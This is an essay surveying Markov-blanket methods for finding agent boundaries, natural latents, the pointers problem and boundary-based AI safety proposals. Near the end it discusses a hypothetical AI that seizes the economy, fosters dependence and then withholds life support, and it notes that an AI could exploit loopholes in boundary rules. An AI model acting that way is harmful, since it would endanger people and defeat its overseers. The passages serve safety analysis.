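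Beck and Ramstead conclude that their work settles the objection that blankets can't describe moving things. It does show that a model with a moving border can fit a flame. But the model assumes that certain terms are missing from its equations, so every solution has a border in this sense, including the less sensible ones. They judge the labels by the score and by human intuition, and do not report how much information the inside still carries about the outside once we know the border. The algorithm also doesn't divide the border into inputs and outputs, so it doesn't recover what Demski wanted.

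They also warn that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. It assumes that each summary variable depends linearly on the others and treats any departure as noise. Its labels also change regardless of what the border does, so the assignment of elements to labels quickly becomes uncertain once the data stop.

Later work with the same algorithm shows how much the result can depend on the user. Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats the surface of a product as a Markov blanket. The algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support most strongly, whether or not it is useful to a designer, so Possati adds a penalty for boundaries that don't do what the designer requires. When the data fit several types of boundary, these requirements determine which one is chosen, and if the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the result. This is sensible for designing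 a cup, but a biologist who did the same would be assuming part of what the calculation was supposed to find out.

### Clusters with a tolerance for leaks

Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery (December 2025) looks for agents in recordings of many unlabelled variables over time. It has five steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, so that variables in a cluster have high mutual information.
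3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to the second step.
5. Sort each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal states, and count everything else as external.

Zarncke allows for leaks because every real boundary has some. With a prime for the next moment, the test in the third step amounts to requiring

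MI(I′; E′ | I, S, A) ≤ ε

where I, S, A and E are the internal, sensory, active and external states. So once we know the present state of the cluster, its next internal state should tell us almost nothing about the next state of the outside.

This test can miss leaks that Critch's measure detects. Suppose the leaky bit copies the outside directly one time in ten, and the outside is a new coin flip at every step. The next flip is independent of the one the inside just copied, so the quantity above is zero, even though infiltration is 0.05 bits. The test detects a direct influence only if the outside's next state still carries information about the state that influenced the inside.

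Zarncke tried the method on simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment, and describes several failures. Agents that interact or share resources quickly merge into one. The fourth step helps explain this. If two controllers draw on the same battery, each one's next state carries information about the other's, so the clusters fail the test and the method is rerun with fewer, larger ones. A larger ε would keep the controllers separate, but would also accept divisions that leak for other reasons. Zarncke thinks an agent's real boundary lies where it can have an effective policy linking inputs to outputs, which may not be where the leak is smallest.

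Separate solar panels that respond identically to sunlight also count as one agent. Their variables have high mutual information because the sun drives them all, so they are grouped into one cluster, which then passes the test. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. If the purpose was to count agents, it would be a mistake, similar to the one Kenton and colleagues' method makes when a human and a robot share a goal.

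The method also needs many samples to correctly classify variables that rarely change. Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers to avoid such variables, so the successful runs used data suited to the method. An unrecorded common cause can produce false boundaries. An agent that learns during the recording may no longer fit the pattern found earlier. Zarncke expects particular trouble with agents built on large language models, which may run on several computers and depend on human operators.

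The method doesn't solve Eisenstat's problem either. Each cluster is a fixed set of variables, which works in the simulations because each variable belongs to one controller or to the environment throughout. If each variable instead described what was at a fixed place, a grasshopper would pass from one cluster to the next as it moved. Zarncke suggests first converting the data into quantities that stay with an object as it moves, perhaps with a neural network that picks out objects, but has not built this into the method. Zarncke says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

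### Cheaper searches

Checking every possible boundary takes too long when there are many variables. Hallgren proposes a faster method in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*. We draw a line between every two variables and give it a weight equal to their mutual information. We then find the *minimum cut*, the division of the variables into two groups that cuts lines with the least total weight. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm does this efficiently, and we don't need to say in advance which variables to separate.

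Hallgren's only example is a table of invented numbers for a cell with three internal variables, two in the membrane and three outside. Adding up the table's entries, a cut between the membrane and the outside costs

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 bits,

and a cut between the interior and the membrane costs 2.4. (Hallgren gives 1.8 and 2.2, having left out one entry of 0.2 from each sum.) The first is the minimum, so the method puts the membrane with the interior, and Hallgren identifies the two membrane variables as the Markov blanket.

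Finding a Markov blanket and finding a minimum cut are different problems, though Hallgren says they are the same. Let Z again record whether two independent fair coins, X and Y, differ, so that no two of the three share any information. Add a variable W that has 0.1 bits of mutual information with X and is otherwise unrelated to the other variables. Separating Z from the other variables cuts a weight of zero, while separating W cuts 0.1. The minimum-cut method therefore ranks separating Z above separating W, even though Z shares a full bit with the other variables and W shares only a tenth of a bit.

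Zarncke's clustering step also relies on pairs, so it can miss the same kind of relationship. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) partly addresses this problem. An older algorithm builds a target variable's blanket by adding other variables one at a time if the target still depends on them given those already included. The new version also tries adding sets of variables together, so it can detect when X and Y jointly determine Z. It provably finds the correct blanket under certain assumptions, but someone must choose the target first.

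Boundaries may also differ with the scale of description, for example between molecules and organs. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the scale with the most *effective information*, which is how much knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one when all present states are equally likely. Suppose a system has eight states. One always leads to itself, and each of the other seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability. The system's effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we treat the seven as a single state, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and its effective information rises to 1 bit.

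The proposal is to find the best scale in this way and then look for weak links between clusters. It predicts that in systems shaped by selection, the boundaries found at these weak links will be the boundaries of agents. This is still a conjecture, with no experimental support.

Instead of looking for a boundary, we could measure how well each part of space is screened from the rest. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, defines the *blanket density* at a point as

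ρ = 1 − MI(I; E | B) / MI(I; E)

We estimate the density by drawing two circles around the point. Everything within the smaller circle is the inside I, the ring between the two is the border B, and everything beyond the larger one is the outside E. A density of 1 means the ring screens off the inside from the outside completely, and 0 means not at all.

Knowing a border's state can also increase the dependence between the two sides, as it did with the flux around Pearson's spots, and the formula then gives a negative number. Pearson's main results correspond to −0.73 for flux and 0.19 for the concentrations at the edge. Possati's procedure replaces values outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 with the nearest limit, which would hide the difference between a border that leaves the dependence unchanged and one that increases it.

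Possati says that blanket density doesn't assign regions to particular agents, and the simulations of how agents move take the density map as given. Density can also be high where there is nothing to find. With a wide enough border, Pearson's control disks would score close to 1, as the spots would.

Beck and Ramstead's fuse is still the best evidence that an algorithm can follow a boundary whose path depends on what it meets, but a flame is not an agent. A harder test would simulate the grasshopper, give an algorithm only the contents of the cells, and check whether the labels follow the insect on both sides. One could then measure the leak in new runs, and change the light at the supposed border to see whether the inside responds. Neither Beck and Ramstead nor Zarncke tried this.

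## How boundaries relate to natural abstractions

Any search for a boundary starts from variables that somebody has chosen, and a different choice can put the boundary somewhere else. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives some reason to think that the choice isn't arbitrary. Wentworth divides it into three claims in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP:

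- Many different kinds of minds will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, or *abstractions*, because the physical world favours them.
- These are mostly the concepts that humans already use.
- They mostly consist of information that still matters far from where it started.

A water bottle contains a vast number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and someone who wants to pick it up needs to know little else.

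Wentworth thinks an agent is an abstraction too. Physics has no fundamental barrier between an agent and its environment, so Wentworth expects a general theory of abstraction to explain where the line between them comes from.

### What survives at a distance

The third claim already relies on Markov blankets. If a small region of space is surrounded by nested shells, and each shell is a Markov blanket, any information from the region that affects things far away has to pass through every shell. Wentworth's *telephone theorem* states that only information that the shells conserve almost perfectly can get arbitrarily far.

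The chain of coins with 10% copying errors shows why. Coins two steps apart share 0.32 bits, but coins ten steps apart share only about 0.008. Small losses at each step eventually remove nearly all the information, so any that remains at a great distance must be of a kind that is hardly lost at each step.

Wentworth's standard example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. An observer who starts out even slightly uncertain can soon predict the gas only from what the collisions leave unchanged: its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

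In this theory, a blanket is something information must pass through, and an abstraction is the information that gets through many blankets. Different series of blankets, or shells, can therefore give different abstractions. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth and the host discuss a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates. Whether the cartoon or the heart rates get through depends on which beam the shells stretch along. In other versions of the theory, Wentworth looks for parts of the world that share information, which doesn't require choosing shells.

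### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give two conditions that make this precise. Divide some data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over these parts if it meets both:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose somebody secretly picks red or black, then deals one random card of that colour from each of two decks. You can learn the colour from either card alone, so the colour is redundant across the two cards. Once you know the colour, seeing one card doesn't help you guess the other, so the colour also mediates between them.

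This case is exact because a red card never comes with a black one. If every combination of values has some probability, the only exactly redundant variable is a constant, which mediates only if the parts are already independent. Most interesting natural latents are therefore approximate, and we need to measure how large their errors are. The mediation error is MI(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains when we know only one part.

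For an approximate case, imagine a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Somebody flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two runs share about 3.9 bits, because each gives a good estimate of the bias. Here are some candidates for a natural latent between them, with errors in bits:

| Candidate | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
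| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| The more common side in the first run | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| The bias to the nearest tenth | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The bias to the nearest hundredth | about 0 | 2.3 |

The exact bias mediates perfectly between the runs, but no finite run of flips is enough to recover all its digits. A rounded bias is easier to recover but accounts for less of the information the runs share. Longer runs don't remove this trade-off, because the errors in mediation and recovery both depend on how coarse the rounding is compared with the accuracy of the estimate. But the information the runs share keeps growing as they get longer, so both errors become small in proportion to it. Wentworth and Lorell count the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over many rolls, and based on the table, "approximate" seems best read in this proportional sense.

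### What any mediator must contain

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem relates a mediating latent, Λ, to a redundant one, R. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and we can work out R from either X₁ or X₂ alone, then Λ determines R.

To see why, draw the graph

R ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → R

with one copy of R computed from each part. Λ blocks the only path between the two copies, so they are independent given Λ. But they are also always equal. If R could still take two different values once we knew Λ, independent copies would sometimes disagree. So R can take only one value, which means that Λ determines it.

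The proof tolerates errors, and they add up. The middle of the graph contributes the mediation error, and attaching each copy of R contributes at most one redundancy error. The doubt about R that remains once we know Λ is therefore at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell test this on the coin. The exact bias mediates with no error, and the more common side in the first run has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias should therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose. The bound can get much looser with more than two parts, which is why they prefer to treat a thousand rolls of a die as two blocks of five hundred.

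A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every mediator determines it and it determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and can differ only in how they label their values.

### Translating between two minds

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent is a mediator, meaning that it accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also natural, it must be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses.

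Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it has to be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result explains how two people could mean the same thing by "temperature" even if they think about heat in very different ways. It shows that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words go with which latents. They must also agree on how to divide the data into parts. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which two real minds rarely do.

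Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker condition, which requires only that the second part add nothing about the latent once the first is known. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs at exactly the temperatures at which a bather's goose pimples disappear. Someone who has seen the mirror then learns nothing more about the temperature from the bather's skin, but cannot work out the exact temperature from either. Both show whether it is above the fogging point, and that is a natural latent in the strict sense. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they tried to prove that an approximate weak latent always comes with an approximate strict one. One step was invalid, and they published a new proof in August 2026. The result is useful because weak latents are easier to test for in data.

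### Blankets compared with natural latents

If X₁ is the inside of a system and X₂ is the outside, a Markov blanket is a mediator, but its definition doesn't require it to be redundant. In the chain of coins, the border is an exact Markov blanket because it screens off the inside from the outside perfectly. It is a poor natural latent, though, because somebody who knows only the inside or only the outside still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the border, out of a maximum of 1.

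If the copying errors fell from 10% to 0.1%, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.01 bits and the border would nearly be a natural latent. But both sides would then hold an almost complete record of the border's state, which is unlikely for a living border. A person's nerves and the air outside each register only a little of what happens on the person's skin.

The missing redundancy condition also helps explain why there are so many blankets. Adding variables to a blanket gives another blanket, and without that condition the definition sets no upper limit on how much a blanket contains. If a natural latent exists between an inside and an outside, it is the part that all blankets between them have in common. But we have to choose the inside and the outside before we can ask whether a natural latent exists.

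Wentworth and Lorell state their theorem for latents in general. Applied to a boundary, it implies that anything we can work out from the inside alone, and also from the outside alone, must be readable from a true blanket. This gives us a test, because if such information can't be read from a supposed blanket, the blanket doesn't fully separate the inside from the outside.

For example, the permanent coin's value can be determined from either the inside's record or the coin, but the sensor's present state leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it, so that state can't be a Markov blanket.

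The error bound extends the test to imperfect memories. If the stored record is wrong 1% of the time, somebody who knows only the record has about 0.08 bits of doubt about the coin. The leak must then be at least

1 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.84 bits,

and in fact it is about 0.92. This makes it possible to show that a border leaks by checking one remembered fact, without measuring the whole inside and the whole outside.

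But a border can pass the test without being a blanket. In the earlier example of a scene, a receptor and a nerve cell, the noise allows every combination of values, so only a constant can be read exactly from both sides. The test then has nothing to check, even though the blanket condition fails. The test easily detects clear memories but can miss faint correlations.

### Agents as abstractions

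Natural latents could also help identify an agent, if we treat the agent as what its many appearances have in common. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems whose state has two components, one that almost certainly stays the same over some period and one that gets scrambled. The component that stays the same should then be an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

A grasshopper with a missing leg fits this pattern. If we compare photographs of a whole meadow taken an hour apart, we can see in each that the leg is missing, while the insect's earlier posture gives us almost no information about its later one. The grasshopper's unpredictable movement between photographs doesn't matter, because the function that recovers the latent takes the whole photograph as input and can use a different part of each one. Dividing the data into fixed regions wouldn't work, because most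 regions contain no grasshopper and therefore no information about its legs.

Some features take many observations to infer. You can't tell from a single photograph of a sleeping cat whether it is timid, but you probably could from a week of recordings, or from the next week's alone. Grouping observations into long stretches can therefore make a trait redundant, just as splitting a thousand rolls of a die into two halves makes the die's bias redundant.

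A larger difficulty is that the photographs share the stones, the trees and the shape of the hill as well as the grasshopper. Their natural latent includes all of these, so something has to divide it into separate things.

Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which Demski introduces in *Condensation* (2025), attempts this. It gives each group of observations its own latent variable for what the group shares. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a variable for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre and one for the shape all the clusters share. A model that predicts each point from the earlier ones can be just as accurate, but it mixes these facts together.

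Condensation scores a model by adding up, for each set of observations, the information in all the variables that contribute to it. The total should be as close as possible to the information in the observations. In a perfect condensation, any single observation reveals every variable that contributes to it. A concept is a variable together with the more general ones above it. If two people have perfect condensations of the same observations, each person's concepts determine the other's corresponding concepts. The agreement between two natural latents is the special case with one shared variable over all the observations.

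In the meadow, the grasshopper's features would belong with the photographs in which it appears, and a passing dog's features with a different set. If two animals always appear together, though, this method gives them a single variable. We would need finer observations, such as separate patches of each photograph, to tell them apart.

Even such a division would only pick out things, not agents specifically, since a stone also has features that every photograph reveals. It also wouldn't show where those things end. Knowing that a particular grasshopper has five legs helps us recognise it again, but we still wouldn't know whether the air in its breathing tubes counts as part of its inside.

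### Boundaries made of abstract variables

Wentworth's blankets don't have to be surfaces in space, so we could first find natural latents and then look for blankets among them. The temperature of a patch of skin is a candidate variable, because many small pieces of the patch give nearly the same reading. This would partly answer Bruineberg and colleagues' objection that a blanket's location depends on which variables the modeller lists, because the listed variables would have to be natural latents.

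This doesn't solve the problem Demski raises in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* of how to tell a boundary's inputs from its outputs. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth writes that the theory may show which variables belong in a high-level law, but reveals little about how those variables affect each other. Describing a perception-action loop requires saying how its variables affect each other.

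Concepts and agents can also be seen as two examples of dividing up the world with little leakage. We seldom need to go back to the details when using a good concept, just as influences seldom cross a good boundary outside its proper channels. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a similar likeness between abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, and the modular organisation of things like cells. In both, the parts of a chunk interact strongly with each other and weakly with whatever is elsewhere.

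Boundaries and natural abstractions are no longer alike when a small detail inside an agent has large effects elsewhere. A boundary restricts the route that influence takes, whereas an abstraction works because most details have little influence by any route. The exact path of one gas molecule soon stops mattering outside the box, but a slight change in a person's brain can decide whether they book a flight to Lima. The person's boundary may still be perfectly tight, since the change affects the outside world only through their muscles, but a summary that leaves out the brain's state will predict their future badly.

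### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Wentworth claims that the useful summary of a gas is the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on how the gas behaves and hardly at all on who is studying it. If this is true of abstractions in general, and agents are abstractions, then observers should also agree on which things are agents.

One can object that whether a summary is good depends on what it is for. The pressure of a gas is useful to somebody designing a piston, but not to somebody who cares only about which half of the box one particular molecule is in. That person would want to group the possible states of the gas by where that molecule is instead.

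A defender can reply that wanting such a concept doesn't make it usable. Observers can choose which information to discard, but chaos can make the information they want to keep useless for prediction. Suppose each collision multiplies the uncertainty about a molecule's direction by 100. An instrument accurate to one part in 10¹⁰ then gives useful predictions for about five collisions, and making it a hundred times more accurate adds only one more. After that, nobody can predict the molecule's position any better than they could from the energy, number of molecules and volume alone.

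This is a good reply for a gas over periods much longer than the time between collisions. Over shorter periods, a better instrument supports different concepts. Many things are also less chaotic than a gas. The arrangement of ink on a page lasts for centuries, so observers with different interests can keep track of different facts about it.

Differences in senses raise a further problem, because the translation theorem applies only to minds that predict the same observations. A creature that senses only smells and one that senses only light may have no observations in common. They might still converge if they can build instruments that extend their senses, as people have done with infrared cameras, but the theorem doesn't establish that intelligent creatures tend to do this.

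Some concepts may also depend on the kind of mind that has them. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that "love" and "humour" are probably natural for humans but less so for AI systems. A mind without a sense of humour could still learn what makes people laugh, as people have learned how bats navigate, but it would be learning a fact about humans and might have no use for the concept elsewhere. This affects what a mind values more than whether it can understand the word.

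A second commenter doubts one of Wentworth's clues about natural structure, which is how often scientists draw systems as boxes joined by lines. The commenter suggests that these diagrams partly reflect the limits of human memory, because people can't keep track of many interactions at once. For example, nobody has a diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, since it would need an enormous number of arrows.

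Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what words might refer to. Neural networks contain what look like human concepts, and separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways. But babies have similar brains, and the networks learn largely from text and photographs that people made. The evidence therefore shows that minds with similar experience often agree, but not that any mind would.

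Observers may also agree only partially. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) considers a random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one step at each moment. Two observers summarise the walk by recording the position at a few widely spaced moments, then filling in more moments between them. If they choose different moments, none of their variables match exactly, but each of one observer's variables can be predicted fairly well from a few of the other's. The observers therefore have different concepts, but each can translate a concept into a few of the other's.

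So the dispute is partly about what we hold fixed. Once we have chosen the observations, their probabilities and the division into parts, whether a variable is a natural latent doesn't depend on the observer. The same modest realism applies to Markov blankets, but exact natural latents have the advantage of being unique apart from their labels. Somebody still has to choose the parts. In a gas, nearly any two distant chunks will do, because they all give the same temperature. But comparing a person's left half with their right half brings out different features than comparing the person on Monday with the person on Friday, so observers who choose different parts can describe the same agent differently and both be right.

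## What an agent's goals are about

We can know exactly where an agent ends and still not know what its goals are about. Suppose a parent wants a child in another city to be safe. The parent learns about the child only through messages and phone calls, so the goal could be to keep getting good news or for the child really to be safe. The child is usually safe when the news is good, but a forged message can bring good news about a child who is in danger.

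### Goals about the agent's own inputs

Active inference is the account of perception and action that Friston and others base on the free energy principle. It treats a goal as a strong prior expectation that the agent acts to fulfil. On this account, people strongly expect to be well hydrated, and when their bodies signal otherwise, they drink until the signals match the expectation.

A strong expectation can be a belief or a goal. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of somebody who is sure they will get hungry if they don't eat, which is only a belief. "I will be well fed" is a goal, because the person expects it to be true and has to eat to make it true. People normally revise a belief when evidence contradicts it, but they try to change the world when evidence contradicts a goal. The post suggests a continuum between the two, based on how much the expected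 event depends on the agent's actions.

Any utility function over observations can be rewritten as an expectation. *Active inference* (2019) gives the rule that the probability of an observation o is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility:

P(o) = e^U(o) / Σ e^U(o′)

If good and bad news are the only possibilities, and the parent values good news 4.6 units more than bad news, the parent "expects" good news with probability 0.99. The theory therefore has no separate reward function. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, the agent's preferences come from its model of the world, although one can read the logarithms of the model's probabilities as rewards.

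The drawback is that the same probabilities then have to express both what is likely and what the agent wants. Someone who assumes they will be a millionaire next week, and works out what they must have done to get there, will probably conclude that they bought a lottery ticket, even though buying one is a poor way to get rich. Active inference uses a more careful calculation that also accounts for what is achievable, but *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) traces several of active inference's problems to the way it builds the desired future into the agent's probabilities.

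If a goal is an expectation about inputs, it also seems that a faked input could satisfy it. Suppose the parent can either pay for a safer flat for the child or rig their own phone so that it always shows good news. They can't do both. Without the rigging, the messages are honest. Active inference compares plans by their *expected free energy*, and the plan with the lowest score wins. The score adds up two things: how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones (a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and how unpredictable the signals would be to somebody who knew the true state of the outside. The second part is zero for both plans, because an honest message depends only on whether the child is safe, and a rigged one never changes. If the parent's preferred probability of a good outcome is 0.99, the scores are:

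| | Safer flat | Rigged phone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the child is safe | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Probability of good news | 0.95 | 1 |
| Score if the preference is about messages | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Score if the preference is about the child | 0.04 | 0.43 |

A parent who has preferences about the child pays for the flat, while one who has preferences about messages rigs the phone. Curiosity doesn't prevent the rigging, because the score already credits the honest messages with the information they provide.

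Active inference allows an agent's preferences to be about either the observations it wants to have or the states it wants to be in, as *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) explains. *Possible Principles* defines its score using preferences over external states. So the theory doesn't require goals to be about inputs, but someone has to decide what the preferences are about.

An agent with preferences over states can still cheat in some ways, because it has to rely on its own estimate of the state. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* describes a person who wants to be successful and is considering applying to a prestigious university. A rejection would be evidence of failure, so the person decides that the courses weren't interesting anyway and applies somewhere easier. This protects the person's belief that they are successful without making them more successful.

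What counts as an input also depends on where we draw the boundary. *Possible Principles* notes that researchers in active inference usually draw it around the brain and treat the rest of the body as outside it. On that view, a drug that stops a thirsty person's throat from feeling dry fakes an input, just as the rigged phone does.

### Goals about things in the agent's model

Most parents would refuse to rig the phone, which suggests that their goal isn't about messages. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which we infer from the light and sound that reach us. People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, the parent wants the child to be safe even if the parent will never find out.

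Suppose somebody else, such as an AI system, wants to help the parent achieve this goal. It needs to know what "safe" refers to. Wentworth gives three reasons why this can be hard:

- The variable may not correspond to anything in the world or in the helper's model. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and there may be no ghosts.
- The person may never estimate it. We can value the happiness of people we will never meet or think about, because our models of the world contain far more than we ever work out.
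- The person's observations may not determine it. Somebody may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, and never learn whether this happened.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it. People therefore rank this world about the same as an otherwise identical world without the genocide, although they would much prefer the one without it. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and people rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

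Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures wouldn't fix this. They would have to predict everything each action would do, using an accurate world model in which the action makes sense. For instance, someone from the Middle Ages couldn't rank proposals for genetic engineering.

The AI should presumably pursue what people value rather than what they think they are getting, but it isn't clear what this means if the latent variables exist only in a person's model. Wentworth describes a dilemma. If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes and may predict badly. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the things the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find out what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to.

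An agent with a bad model can still have a goal that is about something real. People wanted to avoid smallpox long before they knew about viruses, and many had wrong theories of what caused it. Vaccination still gave them what they wanted, because their concept of the disease picked out a real pattern of fevers, blisters and deaths. Wentworth similarly argues that an alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. So we need a way to tell concepts like "smallpox" from concepts like "ghost".

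### Goals about things that other minds represent too

An agent's goals may be about natural latents, which can be recovered from any one of several parts of the world. By Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, a helper who makes the same predictions as another person already has that person's natural latents in some form. Somebody who wants a room to be at 20 °C can therefore get help from somebody whose theory of heat is very different but makes the same predictions.

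For goals about natural latents, this deals with the first problem on Wentworth's list. It also makes faking harder. The child's safety affects what the child says on the phone, what the child's friends report and whether the child turns up for work. If each of these is enough to tell whether the child is safe, someone who wants to deceive the parent has to fake all of them.

But somebody who controls all of the parent's sources can still deceive the parent, which is awkward for the theory. The calls, the friends' reports and the employer's records then agree because they all follow the deceiver's story, so that story is the natural latent over everything the parent observes. The child's safety would be a natural latent only over other observations, such as what a neighbour sees and what a doctor finds. To say that the parent's goal is about the child and not the story, we need a reason for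 choosing those observations instead.

Natural latents don't solve Wentworth's other two problems either. They can help explain what "safe" means, if the same pattern of health and freedom from danger shows up in many people's lives, but that doesn't show whether this child is safe. In the hidden genocide example, too, the concept is clear but the evidence is missing. The theory also doesn't help with goals that aren't about natural latents. If someone wants the ghosts in their house to be happy, we may be able to show that nothing in the world corresponds to the ghosts, but we still have to decide what helping this person would involve.

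### Boundaries as goals

A goal can also be about a boundary, the agent's own or someone else's. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch says that a living system's boundary isn't entirely a matter of its own subjective judgement. Anybody can see roughly where a person's skin is without knowing what the person wants. In a later post in the series, Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, because different observers can often see the same boundary but can infer preferences only from behaviour.

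In *acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in a way that depends on the consent of whoever is on the other side. An example of such a norm is "get my consent before entering my home", as opposed to "copy this season's fashions". Critch expects many different societies to arrive at norms for respecting boundaries, partly because someone who thinks about such a norm can easily imagine others thinking about it too.

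Boundaries also matter in bargaining. Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 if they agree on how to split it. A standard solution, due to John Nash, maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if the talks failed. If both would go home with nothing, the product is x(100 − x), where x is Ann's share, and they get £50 each. Now suppose Ann can threaten to do £40 of damage to Ben's house if they don't agree. The product becomes x(140 − x), and Ann gets £70. Critch points out that a fallback like "go home and do your own thing" works only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation, and suggests that we can use boundaries to identify which fallbacks to protect.

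Two others have turned this into a proposal for AI safety. In *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024), Lakin stresses that boundaries, which Lakin prefers to call membranes, don't necessarily depend on preferences. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin suggests agreeing on a minimal membrane for every being that humanity values. If these membranes stay intact, each being should largely stay safe and keep control of what is inside its own. Similarly, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), the AI researcher known as Davidad hopes to use boundaries to write formal rules against harming people and disrespecting their autonomy. Both present such protections as a minimum that leaves out much of what people want.

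Davidad's definition of a violation builds on the idea of prediction error. We start with a simplified model of a person, in which the outside affects them only through the usual channels, such as their senses. An action violates the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse, compared with the best model that has the same variables but allows any influence to cross. A commenter asked Davidad about several cases:

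| Action | Does it violate the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting somebody by talking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of somebody's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably |
| Showing somebody an advertisement | Maybe |

The concrete counts because the model assumes people can walk to nearby streets. But Davidad says that if the person was already effectively a prisoner, more concrete would make no difference. The definition therefore gives less protection to people who have already lost their freedom. Davidad calls advertising a weak point and thinks psychological harm needs further criteria.

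The second case shows how much harm is possible without crossing a boundary. Davidad would therefore add a short list of positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he also accepts that the standard probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows within the boundary.

One commenter imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates minds Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never lets Steve find out. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary, yet something he cares about goes very badly. This is the pointers problem again, since people's values extend to things they will never observe. We could reply that the new minds should have protected boundaries too, so Bob would be violating theirs, though not Steve's. The commenter accepts that such patches are possible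 but doubts that people could find every loophole that a clever AI could.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes an example of harm by omission in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer manage without it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Lakin replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply extends the boundary to include agreements, which are much harder to observe than physical boundaries such as skin.

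Another commenter argues that every definition of a membrane faces a dilemma. If the membrane is small, it will be easy to torture or destroy somebody without piercing it. If it is large enough to prevent this, people's membranes will overlap constantly and everyone will have to pierce them all the time. We would then need rules about implied consent, which would make the membranes redundant. Somebody else replied that the commenter had asserted this without proving it, which is true, but the examples fit the dilemma well. Once boundaries include food supplies, property and promises, two people can have claims to the same field.

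A third commenter points out that boundaries such as property lines depend on local law and custom, so people have to choose them. Even bodily boundaries raise questions like how much alcohol one person may serve another before it becomes a violation. Others can check whether somebody has crossed such a boundary only after everyone has agreed where it is. So the advantage Critch claims boundaries have over preferences applies mainly to the narrowest boundaries.

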